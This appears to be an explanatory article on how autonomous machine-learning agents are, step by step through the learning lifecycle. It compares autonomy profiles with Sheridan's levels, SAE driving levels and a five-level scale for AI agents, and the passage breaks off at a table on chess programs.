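# Degrees of autonomy in machine-learning agents: which steps of the learning lifecycle still need people

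## What does it mean for a machine-learning agent to be autonomous?

A machine-learning agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, using patterns that software has extracted from data. Spam filters, music recommenders and driverless cars are all examples. Many of these agents are called autonomous because they run for long stretches without human involvement, but people still chose and labelled the data, tested the result, and will probably have to step in when conditions change. Whether an agent counts as autonomous depends on which of these activities it is expected to do without people, and computer scientists, philosophers and policymakers have not always meant the same ones.

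### Agents and models

Russell and Norvig, in the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, define an agent as anything that senses its environment and acts on it. They concede that even a pocket calculator would qualify, since it displays 4 when given 2 + 2, but they intend the definition as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Poole and Mackworth, in the textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments*, count a thermostat as an agent. Some definitions have since become narrower, but Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard one. They report that OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic reserves the word for systems in which a large language model (the kind of text-producing model behind chatbots)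 directs its own processes and tool use.

A spam filter is one of the simplest useful agents. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, scores each incoming message and marks it as junk if the score is high enough. Part of the score comes from fixed rules, such as one that looks for the word "Viagra", and part comes from a Bayesian classifier, a small piece of machine learning. According to the manual for SpamAssassin's training tool, *sa-learn*, the classifier keeps a database of words and other fragments, with a count of how often each has appeared in spam and in wanted mail ("ham"). It uses those counts to estimate how likely a new message is to be spam.

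The filter's model is the database together with the arithmetic that turns it into a probability. More generally, a model of this kind is a function *f* that maps an input *x*, here a message, to an output *y*, here "spam" or "ham". *Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster 2024) describes how training produces such a function from labelled examples. Training starts with pairs (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), where each *y* is the answer that people consider correct, and a fixed set *F* of candidate functions. It then searches *F* for the function that satisfies *f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for as many of the pairs as possible. SpamAssassin's classifier builds its model by counting rather than searching, but it also produces a function from examples. Execution is the use of a trained model to produce outputs or actions, as when the filter computes *f*(*x*) for a new message. Execution by itself does not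 change *f*.

### The executing part and the learning part

*Machine Learning in Artificial Intelligence* (Kühl, Goutier and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent's structure in terms of this difference between training and execution. Sensors and actuators form the agent's front end. An executing part behind them applies a trained model to the sensor data. Some agents also have a learning part, which builds the model and updates it with feedback from the environment.

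Kühl and colleagues call an agent without a learning part a simple-reflex agent. Its developers trained the model once, and nobody has updated it since. One of their examples is an early warning system for pneumonia in hospitals. They call an agent whose model keeps changing a learning agent, and cite a music playlist recommender and a controller for heat-pump thermostats as examples.

Both labels come from Russell and Norvig, but Kühl and colleagues use "simple reflex" differently. In the textbook, a simple reflex agent reacts only to what it senses at the moment, not to anything it sensed before. An agent that follows the rule "if the car in front is braking, brake" qualifies, whether a programmer wrote the rule or training produced it. A filter that kept track of earlier messages from the same sender would fall outside the textbook's category, but Kühl and colleagues would still call it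 simple-reflex as long as its model stayed fixed.

Russell and Norvig's textbook describes a learning agent with four parts. The performance element selects actions, and the learning element changes the performance element so that it does better in future. The critic gives the learning element feedback based on a fixed performance standard, and the problem generator suggests actions that the agent might learn from. In one example, an automated taxi makes a quick left turn across three lanes of traffic. The critic detects other drivers swearing, and the learning element forms a rule against the manoeuvre. Russell and Norvig say the performance standard must stay outside the agent, which must not adjust it to suit its own behaviour. Even an agent that does all its own learning therefore works to a standard of success that it did not set.

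### The eight steps of the lifecycle

Building a model and keeping it in use takes much more than a training algorithm. Kühl and colleagues divide the machine learning lifecycle into eight steps. They list the steps without discussing each one, but accounts of working practice show what people have traditionally done in them.

1. Data source selection is the choice of where the examples will come from. For a spam filter, the administrator can use the server's own mail or a public collection, and the SpamAssassin manual urges people to avoid the public collection because it may skew the results.
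2. Data collection is the gathering of the examples. The engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study, find new data and bring them into a central store; a mail administrator saves messages, ideally at least 1,000 of spam and 1,000 of ham.
3. Preprocessing turns raw data into something an algorithm can use. People remove inconsistent records, deal with missing values and often attach labels, all tasks that appear in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024); for SpamAssassin, somebody has to sort the training mail by hand.
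4. Model building covers the choice of algorithm, the adjustment of its settings and the training run. In classical machine learning, according to the survey *Automated Machine Learning* (2018), people pick the tools and adjust the settings themselves.
5. Evaluation is the test of the model on examples that played no part in its training. An engineer chooses a measure such as accuracy and checks whether the new model beats the one already in use.
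6. Deployment puts the model into the live system. In the workflow that *Assessing the Use of AutoML for Data-Driven Software Engineering* (2023) describes, this job falls to machine learning engineers and software developers.
7. Execution is the model's everyday use. People may still check its outputs or overrule them, as a user does who fetches a wanted message out of the junk folder.
8. Improvement keeps the deployed model accurate. Engineers watch its performance, collect its failures and retrain it, which means updating it with new data.

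The last step exists because spammers change their wording, and patterns from last year's mail become less accurate, an effect researchers call concept drift. The SpamAssassin manual warns that the filter's data will go stale without regular training.

Other papers divide the lifecycle differently. *Large Language Models in the Data Science Lifecycle* (2025), a mapping study of the literature, found no universally accepted version, though the competing frameworks have much the same stages. The governance survey *SoK* (2021) includes retiring the model as a stage. In practice the steps also repeat, since the team goes back to the settings or the data after a poor evaluation.

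A more important omission from the list of eight is problem formulation, the decision about what the model should predict or achieve. The list begins with data, whereas many other versions begin with this decision. Kühl and colleagues do mention elsewhere that a human user defines the problem. Karmaker and colleagues, in *AutoML to Date and Beyond* (2020), put problem formulation among the vital points at which automated tools still required people. Even for a spam filter, the decision is harder than it looks, because whether a newsletter that the user signed up for years ago counts as junk depends on what somebody wants, which can't be determined from the mail alone.

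### Automation and autonomy

A machine can take over a step without becoming autonomous in it. In automation, a machine carries out a fixed task that people have specified. SpamAssassin, for instance, deletes old entries from its word database once the database holds more than 100,000 entries and a few other conditions are met. Programmers wrote the whole procedure in advance. An autonomous machine must make some of the choices itself, so that it can cope with circumstances its builders did not spell out. In a review of the philosophical debate, Schuster found two recurring requirements: the programmer must not have hard-coded the whole path from input to output, and some flexible learning must take place.

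Russell and Norvig use the dung beetle to illustrate a lack of autonomy. The beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance of its nest. If somebody takes the ball away en route, the beetle still makes the movements of plugging the nest. Evolution built in the assumption that the ball would still be there, and the beetle cannot revise it.

The same contrast separates two research programmes. AutoML (automated machine learning) software does part of the work of building a model, such as choosing the algorithm and its settings. The review *AutonoML* (2020) sets a further aim, autonomous machine learning, in which systems design, build, deploy and maintain models themselves, and people ideally only set the task and provide expert knowledge. The boundary between the two is not sharp. A script that retrains a filter every night on the same two folders is automation, even if its algorithm is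 sophisticated. If the software also detected that its data was out of date, looked for better data and judged whether the new model was fit to use, it would begin to seem autonomous.

### Two meanings of autonomy

Textbooks also disagree about what autonomy is. Poole and Mackworth define an autonomous agent as one that "acts in the world without human intervention". Their semi-autonomous agent has a human in the loop, who may supply perceptions or carry out the task. Their distinction depends on whether people take part while the agent is working.

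Russell and Norvig judge an agent's autonomy by where its knowledge comes from. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on "the prior knowledge of its designer rather than on its own percepts", where percepts are what its sensors deliver. The 2021 edition, which Schuster quotes, adds the agent's learning processes to its percepts. Russell and Norvig still think designers should give an agent some initial knowledge, because an agent with no experience would otherwise have to act at random. Evolution similarly gives animals reflexes that keep them alive long enough to learn. After enough experience, the agent's behaviour can become effectively independent of its initial knowledge.

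An agent can count as autonomous under one of these accounts but not the other. A mail filter made entirely of hand-written rules will sort mail all night with nobody present. That makes it autonomous for Poole and Mackworth, but Russell and Norvig would say it has almost no autonomy, because everything it does comes from its designers.

By default, SpamAssassin's auto-learning feeds some messages into the filter's own training "without user intervention", according to the SpamAssassin documentation. A message that scores above 12.0 can be learned as spam, and one that scores below 0.1 as ham, though people can change both thresholds. The score comes from the filter's other tests and leaves out the Bayesian classifier's own verdict, because the developers found in experiments that a classifier trained on its own verdicts did not work well. Nobody labels the messages, but the labels still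 depend indirectly on the designers' knowledge of spam.

Russell and Norvig's wording also leaves unclear whether a filter is autonomous in the common case where a company trains it once, on a large set of messages that hired workers have labelled. The filter does not depend on a designer's list of suspicious words, but it hardly learned from its own percepts either, since people chose the examples and supplied the answers.

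### Acting and learning

In November 2023, the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, revised their definition of an AI system. The revised text states that AI systems vary in their autonomy and in their adaptiveness after deployment. OECD's *What is AI?* reproduces a passage from the explanatory memorandum that followed (OECD, 2024), which defines autonomy as the degree to which a system "can learn or act without human involvement" once people have delegated autonomy to it and automated the process. The passage adds that human supervision can occur at any stage of the lifecycle, from design and data collection to operation.

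The definition covers both learning and acting without people, but it joins them with an "or". A filter that sorts mail alone with a fixed model has some autonomy under this definition, and so does a filter that retrains itself but needs a person's approval before it moves any message. A single degree of autonomy would not tell them apart. Adaptiveness does not solve this problem, because it concerns whether a model keeps changing after its initial development, not who changes it. A filter is adaptive even if its owner does all the retraining by hand.

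It is clearer to separate autonomy in acting from autonomy in learning. Autonomy in acting is how far an agent carries out its task without people while it is in use. Autonomy in learning is how far its model is built, tested and updated without people. Lassiter and Bent similarly list autonomy and "learning and adaptation" as separate dimensions of an agent, and the definitions they quote from OpenAI and Anthropic concern only acting. Russell and Norvig's idea of autonomy differs slightly from autonomy in learning because it depends on where the knowledge comes from rather than who does the work.

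The difference matters because developers can test an agent with a fixed model before release, and the results should hold for as long as its surroundings stay much the same. If the agent keeps learning, the OECD warns, later changes may invalidate the assurances its developers gave at deployment, and they would need assurances for all its future versions as well. Most agents that people call autonomous got that label because they act on their own. Kühl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes account of traffic signs. It already has a high degree of autonomy, but people may still have to help it learn what a new sign means.

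## How can autonomy be described step by step?

In a few paragraphs, Kühl and colleagues propose describing an agent's autonomy in more detail by looking at each step of the machine learning lifecycle separately and working out how much of it still depends on people. Their example is the car that obeys traffic signs but may need help with a new one. They first published the paper in January 2019, slightly earlier than its usual date, in the proceedings of the 52nd Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in April 2020.

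### The continuum

Dividing an agent into an executing part and a learning part does not show who changes the model, so Kühl and colleagues also consider how much people are involved. They found it hard to draw clear lines between all the forms of involvement, so they propose a continuum. At one end, people are fully involved and the agent has little or no autonomy. At the other, the agent has full autonomy and people do little or nothing "for the delivered task".

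The examples they cite suggest that the continuum is mainly about acting. One at the human end covers prediction markets that combine human and machine forecasts. One at the autonomous end covers an agent that explores unknown environments by switching between previously learned modules. Such an agent may need nobody while it explores, but its place on the continuum doesn't show who chose the training data for the modules or who tested them.

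A separate degree of autonomy for each step would include that information. Kühl and colleagues write that these degrees "can be investigated and may help to characterize the autonomy of an agent", but they do not name the resulting list or write one out. The list can be called an autonomy profile, with one entry for each of the eight steps from data source selection to improvement. The entries can be words such as "low" or "high", since numerical scores raise problems of their own.

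### Easy steps and hard steps

Kühl and colleagues expect the entries to differ. They think it is fairly easy to automate running a finished model, but harder to automate finding a suitable data source for a new problem, retraining, and "self-induced model building", in which the agent itself starts work on a new model. They offer no evidence for this ordering, though there are good reasons for most of it.

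Execution only requires the computer to calculate *f*(*x*) for each new input. Finding a data source for a new problem is much more open-ended, because an existing model doesn't specify where to look or whether the examples in a given place resemble those the agent will meet in use.

Retraining is less clear-cut. A script that retrains a spam filter every night on the same two folders is easy to write, and retraining becomes difficult only when the folders no longer contain the right examples. Kühl and colleagues' claim can also be read more narrowly, to mean that the hard part is finding a data source for retraining. On that reading, the nightly script would not be a counterexample.

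Their claim about model building is compatible with *AutonoML*, the 2020 review. The review describes model training as automated almost everywhere, but it also reports that a typical data scientist still had to select the model, the evaluation measure and the training strategy, and that preparing the data took a notoriously large amount of human time. Software could complete a training run alone once people had made these decisions. Self-induced model building is harder still, because the agent would also have to recognise that it needed a new model.

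### The car and the new sign

Kühl and colleagues say only that the car might still need human involvement to learn a new sign, because it might not be able to "completely learn by itself". Going through the lifecycle step by step shows where people would probably be needed.

Suppose the model sorts each camera image into one of 50 known signs. It has no output for a fifty-first sign, so when one appears, the model keeps running and gives a wrong answer, or at best a low probability for every known sign. Somebody has to notice the problem and decide to add the new sign to the list. That decision is part of problem formulation, which the eight steps leave out.

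Somebody then has to choose a source of pictures, perhaps recordings from other cars or the road authority's own drawings. Collection could be largely automatic if the cars already record their surroundings. Labelling is harder to automate because the pictures show what the sign looks like, but its meaning depends on traffic law. A person can look up the meaning and label the pictures. The car might instead infer the meaning from how other drivers behave near the sign, but then it would also learn from drivers who ignore the sign.

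Software can carry out the training run. The evaluation must show that the new model recognises the new sign and still recognises the other 50, and somebody must decide how many errors are acceptable. The car then needs to receive the new model. Even if the transfer is automatic, the company may require an engineer to approve it first. This approval would be a required human step, meaning that the process cannot continue until a person acts.

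The car's autonomy might therefore be high for execution, fairly high for data collection and model building, and low for data source selection, preprocessing and evaluation. Its autonomy for deployment depends on whether the company requires approval. Its autonomy for improvement is also low, because learning the sign means repeating the earlier steps, with the human involvement they need. This hypothetical profile shows how one car can combine high autonomy in acting with low autonomy in learning.

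### A profile of a working classifier

Hirt, Kühl and Satzger (2017), in *An End-to-End Process Model for Supervised Machine Learning Classification*, describe a real system in enough detail to fill in a profile. All three also worked on the 2019 paper, which cites this one for its account of the lifecycle. Their classifier uses a Twitter user's messages to estimate whether the user is under 18, 18 to 24, or 25 or older. The researchers did not rate the steps, so the degrees in the last column are a judgement based on their account.

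| Step | What people did | What software did | Degree of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source selection | Chose Twitter users with at least 20 messages who state their age | Nothing | None |
| Data collection | Set the criteria | Supplied profiles and messages through Twitter's programming interface | Fairly high |
| Preprocessing | Removed misleading profiles such as bots, assigned the rest to age groups, chose what to count | Counted word sequences, emoticons, hashtags and links | Low |
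| Model building | Picked an algorithm after a trial of several, set the range of settings to try | Searched the settings and trained the model | Partial |
| Evaluation | Chose the measure and the testing procedure | Ran the tests | Partial |
| Deployment | Put the model into a web service | Little | Low |
| Execution | Nothing | Returned an age group for any messages sent to it | High |
| Improvement | Nothing | Nothing | Not done |

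In the evaluation, people and software shared the work. Software split the 781 users' texts into ten parts and held back each part in turn as a test. It used the other nine parts to choose the settings, in a second round of testing with four parts. Each combination of settings therefore needed 10 × 4 = 40 training runs, which nobody would want to start by hand. The result was an average F1 score of about 47%. For a single age group, this measure is

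F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of users the classifier puts in the group who really belong there, and *R* is the share of the group's real members whom it finds.

A single entry for evaluation does not show that people chose F1 as the measure and software calculated it. The choice matters because the age groups were unequal, with 305, 285 and 191 users. If Hirt and colleagues had used plain accuracy, a program that put everyone in the largest group would have scored 39% without learning anything about how people of different ages write.

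In the last row, improvement involves no people because the process that Hirt and colleagues describe ends with deployment. Software does not do the work either, so it would be wrong to call the classifier highly autonomous in that step. An autonomy profile therefore needs a separate entry for work that nobody does. Omitting improvement would matter if the classifier stayed in use, because the phrases typical of each age group change over time. Kühl, Hirt and colleagues later used this kind of classifier to explain such change, called concept drift, in *How to Conduct Rigorous Supervised Machine Learning in Information Systems Research*.

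### Similar descriptions by others

*How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2021) uses a finer grid. It combines ten lifecycle stages with five levels of automation and divides the stages into 43 sub-tasks, so choosing a measure can be separated from calculating a score. It also counts problem formulation as part of the lifecycle. One example in the paper is AutoWEKA, a program that searches for the best algorithm and settings but does not help check the quality of the training data. Its profile would show a high level of automation for model building and none for the data checking just before it.

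Wang and colleagues also surveyed 217 practitioners at a large IT company about how much automation they wanted. The answers varied by stage and by the respondent's role. This suggests that practitioners think about automation stage by stage, but the survey measured preferences, whereas an autonomy profile describes what a system does.

*ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) has since come closer to a real profile of autonomy. It describes how researchers built a language model with 7.39 billion parameters by directing AI agents in everything from data processing to deployment. Nine core contributors then rated the agents' autonomy in different kinds of work. They rated the agents as more autonomous in experimentation, monitoring and deployment than in designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm, which depended more on human judgement.

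These are the opinions of people who worked on the project, and they concern the agents that did the development rather than the finished model. The model can still be credited with autonomy for work that other software did, because autonomy in learning depends only on how much people were involved. A model that other AI systems built and tested without any human help would score high, even if it could never update itself.

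*Data Agents* (2026), an overview of AI systems that work with data, charts each system by its level of autonomy and by the phase of work it does: management, preparation or analysis.

### What the 2019 paper left undone

Kühl and colleagues proposed investigating the individual steps but left that discussion outside the scope of their paper, so they never define what a low or high degree of autonomy would mean in, for example, data collection. In the age classifier's profile, the entry for data collection is "fairly high" because software fetched the messages. Another person could reasonably have written "low", because people decided exactly which users to include.

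They also tested no systems and described their framework as conceptual. They wanted researchers to map real projects onto it, count how many used learning agents, and interview designers of AI systems to check whether the framework was detailed enough. They also called for ways to quantify human involvement in machine learning tasks, to better understand how autonomous current agents were.

To reduce the need for people, Kühl and colleagues suggest transfer learning, which reuses knowledge from one setting in another and might spare people some of the work of starting over. They also point to methods for detecting and adapting to concept drift, but note that successful applications were still rare.

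### The typology of 2022

Three of the four authors returned to the subject in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Kühl, Schemmer and colleagues, 2022), published in the journal *Electronic Markets*. The paper keeps the executing part and the learning part but replaces the continuum with four types of system. The types differ in whether the executing part uses machine learning and whether the system has a learning part. The table gives one of the paper's examples for each type.

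| | No learning part | Learning part |
|---|---|---|
| **Execution without machine learning** | Static AI system: a decision-support tool for traffic management | Adaptive AI system: a rule-based detector of pipeline leaks |
| **Execution with machine learning** | Static ML-based AI system: a classifier of marketing messages on Twitter | Adaptive ML-based AI system: a program that learns to extract information from hidden parts of the web |

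The typology is easier to apply than the continuum. Somebody who knows how a system works can usually answer both questions without estimating a degree, and two people are likely to give the same answers. The typology also separates the use of machine learning from the ability to adapt. The marketing classifier uses machine learning but has a fixed model. Kühl and colleagues point out that this model did not change when Twitter raised the maximum length of a message from 140 to 280 characters. The leak detector can take in new knowledge without machine learning.

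Clear categories also make it easier to count systems. Many AI-based information systems remain static, according to the 2022 article, which cites the study by Kühl and colleagues that used the age classifier as an example. That study covered 121 papers on machine learning from 2010 to 2018. Only two described continuous improvement of the model, and only 31 discussed deployment at all. These figures are weak evidence about systems in use, however. Kühl and colleagues caution that they examined what researchers had documented, which may differ from what the researchers did, and some papers aimed only to show that a method could work.

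The typology does not distinguish systems by who does the learning. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, an adaptive system without machine learning mostly provides the means and triggers for an update, while a person supplies the new knowledge by hand. The web program also counts as adaptive, but it learns from its own experience and can improve without people. Two systems of the same type can differ in this way too. SpamAssassin is an adaptive ML-based system whether it labels its own training messages or a user sorts them all by hand.

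The typology also does not cover the work that precedes deployment. The Twitter age classifier, for example, is a static ML-based system. A second classifier would belong in the same category even if software had found its data, labelled the examples and designed the tests, provided its model stayed fixed afterwards. But the two would have almost opposite profiles for the steps up to evaluation.

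A model that engineers retrain once a year is hard to classify. It changes, but the learning happens on the engineers' computers, and it is unclear whether those count as part of the system. An autonomy profile avoids this question because its entry for improvement can record that people do the retraining.

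## Is autonomy a matter of degree, and is it one quantity?

An autonomy profile has entries such as "low", "partial" and "high", so using one means treating autonomy as a matter of degree. In everyday speech, people often use "autonomous" as a yes-or-no label, which covers too many different kinds of machine. Scharre (2015) observed in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, an essay on military robots, that "autonomous robot" can mean a vacuum cleaner to one person and a killer android to another.

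A machine can also do some parts of a job alone and not others. A self-driving car steers and brakes by itself, but a passenger still chooses the destination. For this reason Scharre thinks it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. The task also affects what is at stake. A toaster and a land mine both use a very simple switch and work without people once somebody has activated them, but nobody would regulate them the same way.

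Even within one task, people and machines can share control in several ways, and Scharre describes three common ones. A semiautonomous machine works for a while, then stops and waits for a person, who is "in the loop". A supervised machine works alone while a person "on the loop" watches and can step in. With a fully autonomous machine, people are "out of the loop" and cannot intervene. A spam filter, for example, could ask the user before deleting each junk message, delete each one after an hour unless the user objects, or delete them all immediately and permanently. If autonomy were a yes-or-no label, it would be unclear whether the version with the one-hour delay counts as autonomous.

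### Ten levels, then four functions

Engineers have used finer scales for a long time. Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025), in *INSYTE*, a framework for classifying AI systems, trace them back to factory automation in the 1950s. The most influential scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. It has ten levels, which describe how an operator and a computer can divide a decision between them. Some of the levels are:

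- Level 1: the person does all the planning and deciding.
- Level 2: the computer helps by setting out the options.
- Level 5: the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves.
- Level 6: the computer chooses an action and carries it out unless the person stops it in time.
- Level 7: the computer does the whole job and must report afterwards.
- Level 8: the computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
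- Level 10: the computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone.

The filter that asks before each deletion is at level 5, and the one with the one-hour delay is at level 6 if it also tells the user what it is about to delete. The important difference is that when the user is away, the junk stays at level 5 but is deleted at level 6. From level 7 to level 9, the computer does the same work, and only the information that reaches the person changes. The scale therefore combines who makes the decision with whether the person finds out about it.

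Sheridan later helped to split the scale up. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They gave separate levels to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A car's satellite navigation, for example, is highly automated in acquisition and analysis, because it finds the car's position and works out the routes without help. It is in the middle of the scale for choosing an action, because it only recommends a route. In an ordinary car it does none of the steering, so no single level would describe it well. European air traffic planners later gave each of the four functions its own numbered levels, according to Porter and colleagues.

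The lifecycle approach also gives each part of the work a separate degree, but it divides up different work. All four functions occur while a system is in use, sometimes within a second, and the person who shares them is usually an operator. In the machine learning lifecycle, they would all fit inside one step, execution. The other seven steps can take months and mostly involve developers and data labellers.

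The four functions can still help describe a lifecycle step. In retraining, software might record how often users fetch messages out of the junk folder (acquisition) and estimate whether the error rate has risen (analysis). An administrator might then decide that the filter needs a new model (choice), and software might run the training (action). An autonomy profile that rates improvement only as "partial" would not show that deciding is the only thing people do, or whether the software could continue if they didn't decide.

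### Objections to a single line

Kühl and colleagues call autonomy a continuum, which implies that it varies by degree and that the degrees lie along one line. Most critics accept that it varies by degree but object to the single line.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues argue in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013) that "autonomy" has two everyday senses, self-sufficiency (the ability to manage without help) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). The early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. They could do a good deal by themselves, but NASA had a large team of engineers manage them in detail because a mistake on Mars would have been very expensive. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify.

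Both errors can occur in learning as well as in acting. One spam filter might retrain itself very well, but company policy requires an engineer to approve each new model. Another might retrain itself without approval and get slightly worse each time. A profile that records human involvement would correctly rate the second filter as more autonomous in improvement, but it would be a mistake to infer that the second filter learns better.

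The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) makes a more practical complaint under the heading "Defining Levels of Autonomy is Not Useful". The Board, which advises the Department of Defense, found that the armed services were spending a lot of time and money defining autonomy and planning how to reach higher levels of it. It traced most of these plans to popular versions of Sheridan's work. Sheridan had offered a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were sharing work at a given moment in a mission, but the planners assigned each vehicle a single level and tried to raise it to the next.

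According to the Board, many functions run at the same time during a mission, and each can divide the work between people and machine differently, in a way that may change as the mission goes on. For instance, a drone might take off alone, follow its route under supervision and leave the choice of what to photograph to its operator. The Board warned that designers who aim for a level of autonomy, rather than for the best combination of people and machine, produce brittle systems that need extra staff to handle what the systems can't. It recommended that designers consider who uses a capability, from the vehicle's pilot up to the mission commander, in which phase of the mission they need it, and what trade-offs it involves, such as between precise results in familiar situations and resilience in unfamiliar ones.

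Bradshaw and colleagues agree with the Board and add seven objections. One is that the order of the levels is not always clear. Suppose a filter deletes junk mail after an hour without telling the user, who can still rescue a message if she happens to look. The delay puts the filter at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but the lack of notice puts it at level 8 or above. Another is that using levels means treating very different kinds of work, such as reasoning and acting, as equivalent.

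Scharre also replaces levels with three dimensions that he considers independent: the machine's relationship to the people who control it, its complexity, and the type of decision it makes. A thermostat in an empty house would rank high on the first dimension because nobody supervises it, but it is very simple and decides almost nothing important.

Levels also have defenders. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017), who helped develop the four-function model, replied to another researcher, Kaber, who had doubted that the model was much use in design. Wickens argued that simplifying the model in places and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns. Porter and colleagues criticise single scales at length but still credit them with helping people compare systems and plan their development. The Defense Science Board had called levels unproductive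 for such planning, though this was an informed judgement based on briefings and site visits, not a measurement of how levels affected the projects.

Many of the objections apply only to giving a whole system a single level. If the division of labour can differ between functions, as the Board says, it makes sense to describe each one separately, which Parasuraman and colleagues had already done in 2000. An autonomy profile does the same for the steps of the lifecycle. But people may still disagree about the order of the degrees within a step, and the steps affect one another. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that automating part of a job creates new dependencies between the parts. If software starts labelling the training mail, for example, somebody may have to check a sample of the labels, a task that didn't exist when people did the labelling.

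Unlike a single line, a profile does not always show which of two agents is more autonomous. Let *a*₁, …, *a*₈ be the degrees for one agent's eight steps and *b*₁, …, *b*₈ the degrees for another's. The first agent is clearly at least as autonomous as the second only if *a*ᵢ ≥ *b*ᵢ for every step *i*. If each agent is ahead in some steps, the ranking depends on how much weight each step gets, and the right weights depend on the purpose of the comparison. Suppose agent A has 5 for execution and 1 for improvement on a scale from 0 to 5, while agent B has 3 and 4. With equal weights, B is ahead with an average of 3.5 to A's 3. If execution counts double, A is ahead with (2 × 5 + 1)/3 ≈ 3.7 to B's (2 × 3 + 4)/3 ≈ 3.3.

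It is less clear whether the degrees are real or only result from describing the work too coarsely. The Board counted any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous, which amounts to a yes-or-no label for each function. Dividing the work more finely removes some of the degrees. Evaluation of the Twitter age classifier was "partial" because people chose the measure and software calculated it, but neither task is partial on its own. Other degrees remain however finely the work is divided. When a deletion goes ahead unless the user objects, a person and a machine share one decision. People may also intervene in the same task as often as once an hour or as rarely as once a year.

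### Two scales for systems in use

The most familiar levels of autonomy today are those for cars, defined by the engineering organisation SAE International in its standard J3016. They run from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5. At level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both, but the driver has to keep watching the road. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the person in the driver's seat can stop watching but must take over when an alert sounds. A level 4 car needs nobody to take over within the conditions it was designed for, which might be one city in reasonable weather. A level 5 car can drive wherever a human driver could.

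The levels of driving automation measure two different things. Each level up to 4 takes some work away from the driver, while level 5 adds places and conditions where the car can drive itself. On a street where both can operate, a level 5 car needs no less help than a level 4 car.

Porter and colleagues found other problems with these levels and similar ones. Carmakers have used labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" because the regulatory definition of level 3 was uncertain. The same number can also mean different things in different industries. A level 3 car has a person as its fallback, but a level 3 ship, on one maritime scale, does not.

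*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy for AI agents that work on a computer, based on the user's role. It illustrates all five with the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

1. As an operator, the user plans and directs the research. The agent suggests search terms or summarises an article on request.
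2. As a collaborator, the user divides the work with the agent and can take over any of it at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences. The agent does the planning and the work, and the user can ask for changes but may not be able to make them directly.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something such as a password, or is about to do something with serious consequences.
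5. As an observer, the user can read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency stop. The agent produces the whole report alone.

In the example, the agent has the same underlying model, tools and computer at every level, and only the design of its interaction with the user changes. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers decide how much autonomy an agent has, and that greater capability does not automatically bring more of it. A program that can only do arithmetic but runs all day without supervision has much more autonomy than a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action. In Bradshaw and colleagues' terms, the five roles measure self-directedness, not self-sufficiency.

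Feng and colleagues exclude capability from their definition of autonomy, but the test they propose partly depends on it. An agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help, and user involvement then increases each round until the agent reaches a required success rate. The least involvement it needs to reach that rate determines its autonomy level. A weaker agent will usually need more help, so the test will give it a lower level even if its developers designed it to run alone.

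A low level on Feng and colleagues' scale does not guarantee that people are involved, because they count whoever makes the initial request as the user, and that can be another AI system. An agent that waits for instructions from a second agent is at level 1, although there may be no person overseeing or instructing either agent.

Neither scale covers training. Two cars can both be level 4 even if one company paid people to label millions of road pictures and the other used no labels. An agent whose user only observes may run on a model that its developers built, tested and froze. Conversely, the filter that retrains itself still needs approval before it moves a message.

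### Where a threshold still makes sense

Autonomy varies by degree, but for some purposes the right question is simply whether any step requires a person. A process with such a step stops there whenever nobody is available, however much of the other work is automated. Suppose a spam filter can collect new mail, retrain itself and run its tests in two hours, but an administrator has to approve each new model and does so only on Monday mornings. The filter can change at most once a week, even with faster computers. Without the approval, it could change up to twelve times a day.

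The boundary between levels 3 and 4 in J3016 is a threshold of this kind, since it determines whether the person in the car may fall asleep. People can still have control beyond that threshold, because whether they must act is a separate question from whether they can. For example, a filter that needs nobody to act can still have a user who overrules it or switches it off, which corresponds to Scharre's person on the loop.

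The answer can also depend on the time period. On Porter and colleagues' scale for independence from intervention, a level 3 system needs a little help, but only if it operates for an extended time. Most spam filters could probably run overnight without human help, but few could run for five years, because of concept drift. Saying that a filter requires no human step during a month of ordinary mail is therefore more precise than saying that it requires none.

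A threshold for autonomy can mislead when the last human step is trivial. Feng and colleagues discuss company safety policies that treat an AI system as riskier if it can complete certain tasks alone, such as earning money. Under such a policy, an agent that needs a user to click "approve" would seem safer than one that doesn't, although the risks are much the same. They also worry about users who approve everything without reading it. In that case too, the required human step makes little difference to what the agent does.

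### From Mac Hack to MuZero

Over the history of chess programs, autonomy in learning has changed while autonomy in acting has stayed almost the same. *The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems* (Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys, 2022) uses this history as an analogy for the development of AutoML.

| Program | What people supplied | What the program did for itself |
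|---|---|---|
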